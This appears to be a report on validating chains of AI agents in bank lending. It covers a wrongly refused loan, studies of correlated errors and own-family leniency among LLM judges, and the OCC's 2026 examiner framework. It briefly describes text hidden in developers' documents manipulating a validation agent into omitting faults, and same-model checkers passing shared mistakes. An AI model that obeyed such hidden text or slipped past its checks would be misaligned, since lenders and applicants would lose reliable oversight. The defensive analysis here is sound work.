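Suppose a lender thinks 20 per cent of its small firms are in financial trouble. Firms in trouble miss a supplier's bill in 60 per cent of months, and sound firms in 10 per cent. When a firm misses a bill, the lender multiplies the probability of each state by the chance of a missed bill in that state, which gives 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 for trouble and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for sound. The probability that the firm is in trouble therefore rises to 0.12 / 0.20, or 60 per cent. The full model also allows for firms moving between the two states.

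In this model, the agent's past observations affect the best action only by shaping its current belief. Dixon gives this theorem as the main reason to validate beliefs directly, since an agent with perfect forecasts and a perfect decision rule will still do badly if its beliefs are wrong. Validators also have to check the list of states. If the list has only one state for inflation, the agent can't distinguish a boom with rising prices from a slump with rising prices, however well it reads the data.

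### The portfolio case

Dixon tried the framework on an agent managing seven US shares, a gold fund and a fund of US government bonds, using market data from June 2024 to June 2026. About once a month, an OpenAI model received recent market and economic data and its own previous beliefs. The prompt asked for the probability of each of five economic states, not for trades. Ordinary software then turned the probabilities into expected returns, blended these with the returns implied by market prices (the Black–Litterman method), and chose holdings with a penalty for risk and a limit of 35 per cent per asset.

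The portfolio grew by 15.9 per cent a year, compared with 23.1 per cent for equal holdings of all nine assets, but it was steadier. Its largest fall was 7.8 per cent, against 11.8 per cent, and its Sharpe ratio, which measures return per unit of risk, was 1.68, against 1.26. Dixon then removed parts of the system. With market data but no beliefs, the ratio was 1.60, and feeding the economic data straight into the return forecasts lowered it to 1.46. He concludes that the beliefs contributed independently. Changing the settings for risk aversion and forecast weight left the ratio between 1.58 and 1.75.

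To test the beliefs themselves, Dixon labelled 18 periods with one state each, based on the returns that followed.

| State | Average belief | Share of periods with this label |
|---|---|---|
| AI boom | 7.4% | 27.8% |
| Soft landing | 7.5% | 22.2% |
| Inflation shock | 16.5% | 16.7% |
| Recession | 13.6% | 0% |
| Crisis | 55.0% | 33.3% |

Dixon calls the inflation state almost perfectly calibrated, but an agent that stated 16.5 per cent every month would match the average just as well. The Brier score is stricter because it averages the squared difference between each month's stated probability and the outcome (1 if the state occurred, 0 if not), so lower is better. Dixon's scores for the five states add up to 0.957, which is worse than the 0.80 that an agent with no information would score by giving each state 20 per cent every month.

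The portfolio had the best Sharpe ratio of the strategies Dixon compared, but its beliefs did worse than uniform guesses. The beliefs may have scored badly because the labels reflect later returns and not the true state of the economy. Constantly expecting a crisis may also have kept the holdings cautious, which would have helped the Sharpe ratio for reasons unrelated to good inference. Eighteen periods are too few to tell, and Dixon calls these tests exploratory. A validator who looked only at the Sharpe ratio would have had no reason to question the beliefs. Two of the comparison strategies, equal weighting and risk parity, have identical results on every measure, which a validator should query because they normally choose different holdings.

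### Beliefs that exist only as text

Dixon could test beliefs because the prompt required them as numbers and the software that chose the holdings received them only in that form. In the loan chain, the risk agent passes a prose profile to the decision agent, and any phrase in it may influence the decision. The bank could have the risk agent add the probability that the true ratio is at least 1.25, but the decision agent might ignore that number. A sensitivity test on the stated probability would show whether it does. Having an ordinary program decide from the number would be simpler.

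Even without probabilities, the bank can apply most of the split to the cabinet-maker's application.

| Part | In the loan chain | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Statements of both accounts; annual accounts | Confirm that the right files reached the retrieval agent |
| Belief | $39,600 a year available for repayments | Compare with a loan officer's figure from the statements |
| Forecast | How likely a firm with a ratio of 1.10 is to repay | Compare with repayments over the following years |
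| Action | Decline | Apply the lending rule to the stated ratio |
| Utility | Interest earned, less losses on loans | Ask what the bank's objective omits, such as the refused firm's loss |

The information was complete and the action followed from the ratio, so the fault lies in the belief. The bank can be more certain of this than Dixon could, because it can check the cash flow against the statements, but nobody can look up whether the economy was in a "soft landing" in a given month.

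Having the retrieval agent report its confidence would help less. Suppose it reports 95 per cent confidence that it has included all regular income, and a loan officer finds income missing from 20 of 100 such files. The bank then knows that the agent is overconfident and can give its reported confidence less weight. But an agent that overlooked the cabinet-maker's rent would probably also report high confidence, so a rule that sent only low-confidence files to a loan officer would not have caught the omission.

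Dixon leaves systems of several agents to future research. In a chain, one agent's belief becomes another's information, so the bank has to repeat the split at every handoff.

### Crediting the agent or the fixed tests

Banks could use AI agents to do some of this testing. Ahmadi Achachlouei (2026), in *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation*, asks how a bank would know whether such an agent helps. Comparing it with manual work is misleading because the bank must first digitise its evidence, match up document versions and automate its standard tests, and these steps save time and find faults on their own. Suppose validating a scorecard takes 100 hours by hand, 60 hours with digital records and fixed tests, and 55 hours with an agent added. A comparison with manual work would attribute all 45 hours saved to the agent, which saved only five of them.

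The proposed comparison therefore has three arms: current practice, a workflow with digital records and fixed tests but no language model, and the same workflow with one agent task added. The agent gets credit for finding a fault only if the fixed tests don't already report it. If an ordinary program could catch that kind of fault, the bank adds a check for it to the fixed tests for the next round, and the agent gets credit only once.

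Ahmadi Achachlouei built a test from six versions of an invented scorecard that estimates default risk from how much of a credit limit the borrower uses. In one version, a wrong weight raises an applicant's score from 536 to 561, past the approval threshold of 550. Another puts borrowers who use exactly 80 per cent of their limit in the wrong group, which understates their default risk by 4.6 percentage points. The scorecard still rejects these borrowers, so a check of decisions alone would miss the error. The fixed tests detect both faults, but not those in the third and fourth versions. In the third, the developer describes the calibration as acceptable although one group had 45 defaults against 20 expected. The fourth lacks evidence on how a variable for the applicant's district affects different groups. The last two versions are sound, and one of them contains harmless differences as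 decoys.

No language model took the test. Five scripted validators with known habits took it instead, to show whether the scoring could tell them apart.

| Scripted validator | Cases right | Faults found beyond the fixed tests | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 6 of 6 | 2 of 2 | None |
| Repeats what the fixed tests report | 4 of 6 | 0 of 2 | None |
| Escalates everything | 4 of 6 | 0 of 2 | 12 unnecessary actions |
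| Reports harmless differences as faults | 4 of 6 | 0 of 2 | 9 false alarms on 14 decoys |
| Believes the developer | 4 of 6 | 0 of 2 | Endorses all 3 false statements |

The four flawed validators get the same number of cases right, and all their correct findings come from the fixed tests. The last of the four resembles JPMorgan's reviewers in 2012, who relied on test results from the office they were reviewing. When Ahmadi Achachlouei added a check of defaults by group to the fixed tests, the validator that only repeats those tests rose to five correct cases out of six without any change to its script.

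The paper claims no result about real agents and no novelty for any single control. It lists nine defects that let earlier versions of the test pass when they should have failed, such as leaving invalid answers out of the failure rate. AI-assisted reviews led by the author found these defects, and no independent auditor has examined the test. Claude Opus 5.5 generated parts of the test code, including the scripted validators. A planned pilot with 24 agent outputs would show whether such a study is feasible, but not whether agents are safe or worth their cost. With $100,000 in fixed costs, $100 per validation and staff at $150 an hour, an agent would have to save more than 67 hours per validation to cover its cost if the bank does ten validations, or more than 14 hours if it does fifty.

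Whatever the results, an agent may propose findings and tests, but it may never waive a test, set a finding's severity, close a finding or approve a model. The agent reads documents that developers wrote, and text hidden in them could manipulate it. Under this rule, a manipulated agent could fail to report a fault, but it couldn't cancel the test that would detect it. Good behaviour in trials doesn't prove that an agent lacks these powers, so the bank has to withhold them through software permissions and test those permissions by attacking them.

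### How often models make the same mistake

An AI checker is worth most when it goes wrong on different files from the agent it checks. Researchers have measured this mainly on "judges", language models that rate or compare other models' answers. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had judges choose the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right in 91 to 93 per cent of cases. But they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The team converts this into a number of independent votes:

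*effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)*

With *n* = 3 judges and a correlation *r* of 0.56, three votes carry about as much independent evidence as 1.4.

Suppose the retrieval agent misses decisive income in 2 per cent of files, and a checker that reads the same statements also misses it in 2 per cent. The chance that both miss it in the same file is 0.02² + *r* × 0.02 × 0.98, where *r* is the correlation between their errors. The retrieval agent gets 200 of every 10,000 files wrong, and the number of those that the checker also misses depends heavily on *r*.

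| Correlation of errors | Missed by both | Caught by the checker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 196 |
| 0.07 | 18 | 182 |
| 0.56 | 114 | 86 |
| 1 | 200 | 0 |

At a correlation of 0.56, more than half of the wrong summaries pass the check. Nobody has published the correlation for reading bank statements, which may be higher or lower.

Other tests find strong overlap between models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine somewhat older models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. Their nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.02 per cent expected if they had been independent. Ambiguous questions could explain part of the overlap, but even on questions where at least 80 per cent of people agreed, the nine votes were worth only 2.7 independent ones. By a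 rough estimate, panels of people were twice as independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters.

Models also tend to choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of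 questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent.

### Leniency towards related models

A checker may also rate text from its own model family too highly. This is difficult to measure because a strong family's answers deserve high ratings. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, addressed this by comparing different judges' ratings of the same family's answers. Across four older open-weight families (models anyone can download), judges favoured their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points, although none rated its own answers. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test, found a modest effect of the same kind in decisions closer to a validator's pass or fail, with judges less likely to call a response unacceptable if it came from their own family. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every medical judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges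 did.

The evidence is mixed. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed 21,828 choices by five models released up to 2024 and found no detectable preference for a model's own text (the estimate was 1.9 percentage points, with a plausible range from −0.8 to 4.6). All five did prefer text written by language models in general, choosing GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones 77 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for people. The paper also cites a test of 20 judges on answers of equal quality, in which eight favoured their own answers and nine marked them down. Żatuchin declares that he runs a company with an interest in the question.

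For the loan chain, shared errors matter more than leniency. A checker that doesn't favour the retrieval agent's summary will still pass it if it overlooks the same deposits the agent did.

### Whether the same model can provide effective challenge

Suppose the bank's validators run a checking agent that compares each summary with the statements, using the same language model as the retrieval agent. They wrote its prompt themselves, and the lending department can't change it. The guidance on effective challenge was written for people, whose objectivity suffers from pay and loyalty. The checker is free of those pressures, which weakened JPMorgan's review, but it can still share the retrieval agent's faults because both run on the same model.

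How much a second run catches depends on why the retrieval agent failed. If the agent misses rent at random in one run out of five, a second run finds it in four out of five of the cases the first run missed. But if the model always mistakes regular round-sum payments for transfers, a second run misses the rent again. Hossain and colleagues trained two judges from the same base model, changing only the random starting point, and the judges' errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39. Adding the second judge to a panel raised the panel's effective number of votes by only 0.11.

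The checker also lacks the standing to get a change made. It can report that the risk agent never receives the statements, but a person has to insist on the change and face the lending department's objections. A checker on the same model therefore doesn't meet the requirement by itself, though validators who do meet it can use one as a tool.

### Ways to restore independence

Switching to another company's model may not reduce shared errors much. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, leading models from different providers had an average error correlation of 0.42, against 0.40 among Google's own Gemini models. The correlation was only 0.07 between leading models and small open-weight ones, but the small models were much less accurate, so using one would reduce the bank's shared errors while adding others. A mixed panel of eleven models was less accurate than the three leading models on one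 test set (91.5 against 93.3 per cent) and more accurate on another (71.3 against 68.0 per cent).

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, offer a way to choose which models to pair using only their outputs. They measured how similar two models' answers to open-ended prompts were by compressing them with a file-compression program, which saves more space when two texts share patterns. They also corrected for the mix of characters. On tests unrelated to the prompts, the most different pairs among 38 models had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the most similar pairs. They have not yet shown that choosing models this way makes a system more reliable.

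Fixed rules offer a different kind of independence, because a program that adds up deposits doesn't read text and so can't misread it the way a language model can. But it can still miss cases its programmer overlooked. Ahmadi Achachlouei checked the invented scorecard with two separate programs but warns that one author wrote both from the same specification, so they could share a mistake.

If a loan officer works out the figures for a random sample of files before seeing the summary, the bank gets answers that no model has influenced. Hossain and colleagues used about 100 trusted examples to estimate how far judges' errors overlap. That was enough because even their best judges were wrong in about 8 per cent of cases. If the retrieval agent misses decisive income in 2 per cent of files, a sample of 100 will contain about two of these mistakes, far too few to show whether the checker makes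 the same mistakes.

Planted errors supply more test cases, but they may overstate how well the checker performs. A tester removes items at random, while the retrieval agent omits items that are hard for a language model to recognise, and a related checker is likely to miss those too. Omissions that loan officers have found in real summaries are therefore a fairer test. The bank also needs to include correct summaries in the test set, because otherwise a checker that flags every file would get a perfect score.

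### More evidence than people can read

Despite these weaknesses, AI validators have the large advantage of being able to read everything. Suppose the loan chain handles 1,000 applications a year and misses decisive income in 20 of them. A loan officer with time to check 50 random files will find about one of these mistakes. A checker that reads all 1,000 files, with the correlation of 0.56 from the earlier example, will catch about nine. If it also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the sound files, the officer will have 58 files to check instead of 50. The gap between what a chain produces and what people can read is much greater for money-laundering alerts that an agent closes in seconds.

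An AI validator may also notice problems that no rule covers. In Ahmadi Achachlouei's test, the fixed tests initially missed the developer's false claim about calibration, though a careful reader could have checked the claim against the default figures. In the loan chain, an AI checker might catch an owner's savings reported as sales, which the fixed checks miss. The pilot would begin to test whether real agents do this reliably enough to justify their cost.

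The checker's flags can't replace the random sample, because they don't show how many mistakes remain. In the example, 11 wrong refusals would still be among the files the checker passed. The pool for the loan officer's sample therefore has to include those files, since they contain every mistake the two models share.

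## The US examiners' framework of November 2026

A bank that lets one AI agent check another may have to justify the arrangement to a government examiner. The US agencies left agents out of their revised model-risk guidance in April 2026, and federal examiners then had no guide written for such systems. On 4 November, the OCC issued a guide for its own examiners in Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence: Supervisory Framework*. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) calls it the agency's most detailed statement yet on how examiners will evaluate generative and agentic AI.

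### A guide without requirements

The US government now uses "super intelligence" as its general name for AI, following an executive order published in October 2026. In AI research, "superintelligence" usually means a system far more capable than people. The OCC applies the government's term to everything that federal law previously called artificial intelligence, including the cabinet-maker's three agents and much simpler software. The agency drafted the text with AI's help, and a person reviewed, edited and approved it.

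The framework sets no new expectations for banks, and the OCC doesn't expect them to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) points out that examiners may still refer to it when they visit a national bank, a federal savings association or a federal branch of a foreign bank. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) notes that the OCC mostly describes what a bank "may" document or "could" consider.

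This limits what anyone can certify, because an auditor needs criteria that a bank either meets or fails, and a bank can't fail a statement about what it "could" do. A bank can write such criteria itself. For example, the OCC wants human reviewers to have enough information, so the bank could require loan officers to open both sets of statements before signing a refusal. An auditor could then test whether loan officers follow that rule.

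### What examiners were already asking

Examiners began asking about AI well before November. In June, one of their main concerns was whether AI tools were using information without authorisation, according to Quartz (2026). By October, Reuters reported, the federal regulators were also asking how banks limit, monitor, audit and shut down their agents.

The usual answer to the June question is "least privilege", giving each agent access only to what it needs. In the loan chain, a bank could cite this principle to defend the orchestration that lost the rent, because the risk agent had no access to the statements. It would be better to give the risk agent read-only access to this one applicant's statements until the application is closed.

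State-chartered banks answer to other examiners. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors, which represents the state agencies, issued an AI Supervisory Framework in September 2026. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) describes it as a risk-based approach for state examiners. Two banks running identical loan chains may therefore face examiners who use different frameworks.

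### Which tier the loan chain belongs in

The OCC's main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible harm from an agent's failure or misuse grows. The agent's technical sophistication matters less. A simple rule-following agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts.

To judge the harm, examiners may look at seven factors, which Steptoe lists. Applied to the cabinet-maker's case, they look like this:

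| Factor | In the loan chain |
|---|---|
| Consequence of the decision | A firm gets or doesn't get $150,000 |
| Reversibility | The bank can reopen a refusal if somebody notices that it was wrong |
| Customer or financial impact | Large for the firm, small for the bank |
| Autonomy | No person approves the decision |
| Data sensitivity | Bank statements, which also show the tenant's payments |
| Explainability | The refusal can be traced to the ratio, but not to the missing rent |
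| Provenance | The language model belongs to an outside provider |

The third factor improves on the model-risk guidance, under which a model's importance depends mainly on the bank's own exposure. An examiner who uses the seven factors can count the applicant's loss directly.

The factors place each system in one of four tiers. Tier 4 is for tools that people fully control and that expose no sensitive data, and Tier 1 is for partly or fully autonomous systems with a high impact on customers or finances. Legal 500 reports that the OCC's examples put "real-time credit decisioning" in Tier 1 and "SI-assisted underwriting" in Tier 2. The loan chain decides by itself, so it belongs in Tier 1. The OCC prescribes neither a scoring formula nor a fixed set of controls for each tier, according to an article on examination practice in the National Law Review.

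A bank could add a loan officer's signature and argue that the chain belongs in Tier 2. But if the officer sees only the profile and the rating, the signature lowers the chain's tier without reducing the risk of a wrong refusal. An examiner should ask what the officer can see before accepting the lower tier.

Assessing the agents separately could also lower the tier of some of them. Mayer Brown advises banks to treat each agent in a provider's managed service as a separate use case, which makes sense for setting permissions. But if the bank also assigned tiers agent by agent, the retrieval agent would probably get a lower tier than the decision agent because it only reads and summarises. The cabinet-maker's case suggests giving each agent at least the tier of the most serious decision that depends on its output.

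### A purpose that can be tested

The OCC's suggestions deal with an agent that starts a new use mid-run better than the model-risk guidance does. According to Mayer Brown, a bank may state an agent's limits "in terms that can be tested", including when it has to abstain or ask a person. The bank may then treat anything outside those limits as a control failure, even if the result looks reasonable. If the retrieval agent estimated three months of missing income, the estimate would be a failure even if it were correct.

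The bank can use the same idea against omissions. The purpose "Summarises the applicant's finances" is too vague to test, and the retrieval agent did not breach it by leaving out the rent. If the purpose were "Assigns every deposit in every account to a category, or stops", the same omission would be a breach. The program that compares deposit totals would detect it, but would not detect every wrong category.

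### Reviewers who can stop a decision

The OCC distinguishes two kinds of human control. With a "human in the loop", a person approves an output or action before it takes effect. With a "human on the loop", the system works by itself while a person watches and can step in. According to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”*, the person in both cases needs the expertise, information, authority and time to reject the result, and clicking a button isn't enough.

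Meeting the condition about time in the loan chain takes many staff hours. If a loan officer needs an hour to work through both accounts, 1,000 applications a year take 1,000 hours, or 25 weeks at 40 hours each. At five minutes per file, the same work takes about two weeks, but five minutes is enough to read the profile and hardly enough to find rent in a second account. A bank that reports "a person approves every decision" should also report how long the person spends on each one.

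Watching from outside works only if decisions are slow enough. Nobody can step in during the 17 seconds that Starling's agent needs for a money-laundering alert, so a person on the loop could at most stop the agent before it handles the next alerts. A loan refusal is less urgent, so the bank could hold each one for two working days before sending the letter, and a loan officer could use that time to open the statements.

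An emergency stop would not have helped the cabinet-maker, because someone has to notice a mistake before anyone has a reason to use the stop. The OCC recognises that an agent may keep running normally in technical terms while doing the wrong thing.

### Updates and suppliers' suppliers

According to Steptoe, the OCC accepts that validating a system once may not be enough when its outputs vary or when prompts, model updates or suppliers' changes alter its behaviour. Han's experiments, in which new releases changed some verdicts, support this. Morrison Foerster writes in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) that a bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of its validation to the possible consequences and the rate of change.

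Neither law firm reports a threshold for how large a change must be before the bank validates again. A bank might also use the wording on adapting independence to justify either more independence or less. For a Tier 1 chain, the principle of stricter controls for greater harm supports more independence.

The supplier may depend on another supplier. If the bank buys its summaries from a data vendor whose agent runs on a provider's model, the bank has no contract with the provider and may not know who it is. The National Law Review article on examination practice calls this a "nested" arrangement and stresses that the bank remains accountable. Auditors' carve-outs also leave the model provider out of the vendor's report.

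The OCC encourages banks to consider whether vendors must announce material changes in advance. Such a requirement is weaker when the vendor relies on another provider, because the vendor can pass on only the notices it receives. That provider may also consider an update minor even though it changes how an agent reads rent.

The bank can look for unannounced changes by sending the same stored applications through the service every week. Suppose the vendor's agent used to find all the rent, but after an update it misses rent in one file out of ten. If five of the stored files contain rent in a second account, the bank has a 41 per cent chance of seeing at least one miss in a week (1 − 0.9⁵). With 50 such files, the chance is above 99 per cent. The set should therefore contain many files of the kinds that have caused trouble before.

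### Little about handoffs

None of the OCC's sixteen components specifically addresses handoffs between a bank's own agents. The closest points in Morrison Foerster's summary are the word "interdependencies" in a list of risk factors and a suggestion that data governance may cover lineage and any new data that prompts and outputs create. The retrieval agent's summary is new data of this kind. If data governance does cover such data, an examiner could ask for the summary's lineage and find that nobody can trace the $39,600 to particular lines in the statements.

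The OCC also says it doesn't mean to imply that banks must add up AI risk across the bank. Under the model-risk guidance, by contrast, banks should consider risk in aggregate, including dependencies among models. US supervisors therefore give more explicit attention to a scorecard that feeds another scorecard than to an agent that feeds another agent, although an agent's prose is harder to check than a score.

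An examiner could still test the handoffs under the OCC's general headings by taking one refused application and asking for everything each agent received. The document leaves that to the examiner's judgement.

### Records and assurance

The National Law Review article on examination practice advises banks to keep enough evidence to reconstruct important outputs and actions, and lists six kinds of record. A second article there, on cybersecurity and privacy, attributes a similar point to the OCC itself, referring to records "sufficient to reconstruct significant AI actions" (National Law Review).

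| Record | For the cabinet-maker's application |
|---|---|
| Inputs | The prompts, the loan terms and the summary as the risk agent received it |
| Sources | The statements of both accounts and the last annual accounts |
| Tool calls | The files that the retrieval agent opened |
| Approvals | Any loan officer's signature, with a note of what the officer saw |
| Overrides | Any decision that a person reversed |
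| System changes | The versions of the prompts, orchestration and language model in use that day |

The list works for a chain if the bank applies it to every agent. If the bank applies it only to the chain as a whole, the inputs are the statements and the output is the refusal, and the bank may not record the summary between them. An examiner could then see that the statements contain rent and that the bank refused the loan, but not which agent left the rent out. None of the six records requires the bank to be able to rerun the old system, which is sensible because the replay experiments show how hard this can be.

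The last of the OCC's six pillars is assurance, meaning evidence that controls continue to work. It covers testing, documentation, outside suppliers, internal audit and independent challenge. Tests may include deliberate attacks and may use language models as judges. Systems that change quickly or act with much autonomy may need more frequent audits. Like an auditor's report on a vendor, this evidence concerns the controls, not individual decisions.

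The OCC has also considered what should happen after a mistake. Legal 500 reports that the bank may identify everyone affected, assess the harm to each and have someone independent verify that the work is complete. If the cabinet-maker complains and the bank discovers the missing rent, an ordinary program can search the year's 400 refused files for regular monthly deposits that don't appear in the summaries. A loan officer then recalculates the ratio for each file the program finds, and internal audit checks a random sample of the rest. The search doesn't require rerunning an agent whose results may vary, but the bank must have kept the statements.

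### The reasons for a refusal

The OCC leaves banks' existing legal duties unchanged, and one of them applies to the cabinet-maker's case. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit to a consumer or a business must be able to give specific reasons. If the applicant is a firm with annual revenue of $1 million or less, the lender must tell it of the refusal within 30 days of the firm completing its application, and must either state the reasons or say that the firm can ask for them. Larger firms get written reasons only if they request them.

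The bank must give the principal reasons, and it can't just refer to its internal standards or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary on Regulation B adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. The explainability factor in the OCC's tiers includes whether staff can trace an output to a rationale good enough for these notices.

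The decision agent's reason was "too little cash flow to carry the repayments". This is specific and names the factor the agent used, so on a narrow reading the bank has complied. But it is false as a statement about the firm, because the real cause of the refusal was the rent missing from the summary.

A lawyer for the cabinet-maker could argue that a reason based on an incomplete figure isn't accurate. The bank could reply that, under the commentary, it must state the factors it considered, and that cash flow was one of them. In 1990, a loan officer who had overlooked the rent would have written the same letter. The duty to give reasons makes a lender disclose its grounds, but it doesn't guarantee that the lender has read the file correctly. In a chain of agents, the duty can therefore test the last step but not the first.

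A clearer breach would occur if the profile's remark that the second account has few movements made the decision agent refuse, but the agent gave cash flow as the reason because that sounded more convincing. The letter would then name the wrong factor. The bank can test for this by raising the ratio in the profile to 1.30, leaving the remark in place, and running the decision agent several times. If it still refuses, cash flow was not the whole reason.

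The commentary doesn't require lenders to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so the letter needs no figures. The bank would still gain by including them, because the applicant knows better than any validator what the summary should contain and would check it for free. If the letter said that the bank had counted $39,600 a year and no rental income, the owner would probably call the same day.

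### The UK, Singapore and the European Union

In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority's statement SS1/23 on model risk has applied since May 2024 to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. Unlike the US definition, its definition of a model allows qualitative outputs as well as numbers, so the retrieval agent's page of prose could count as the output of a model. A British bank covered by the statement would therefore find it harder to argue that the first agent in the chain needs no validation.

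The Monetary Authority of Singapore consulted on Guidelines on AI Risk Management from November 2025 to January 2026. The proposed guidelines would apply to all financial institutions and explicitly cover generative AI and agents. Institutions would keep an inventory of their AI, judge how material each use is and apply controls throughout its life. They would have a twelve-month transition period after the final text. Unlike the OCC, the authority addressed its proposals to the institutions, which gives an auditor something closer to criteria.

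The EU's AI Act goes furthest because it is law. It classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, and the duties for them, which were postponed, apply from 2 December 2027. Makers of these systems must build in automatic logging. A bank that uses one must generally keep the logs for at least six months and assign competent people who can override or stop it. Those people must also be aware of the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, a danger for a loan officer who sees only a ratio of 1.10.

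The Act's rules on credit protect natural persons, so they don't cover the cabinet-making firm if it is a company. They would probably cover a joiner who trades under his own name. For such an applicant, it is also unclear whether the law would treat the chain as one system or three. The Act exempts systems that only do preparatory work for an assessment, and the maker of a retrieval agent might claim that exemption. But the exemption doesn't apply to systems that profile people, and summarising a person's finances for a lender probably counts as profiling.
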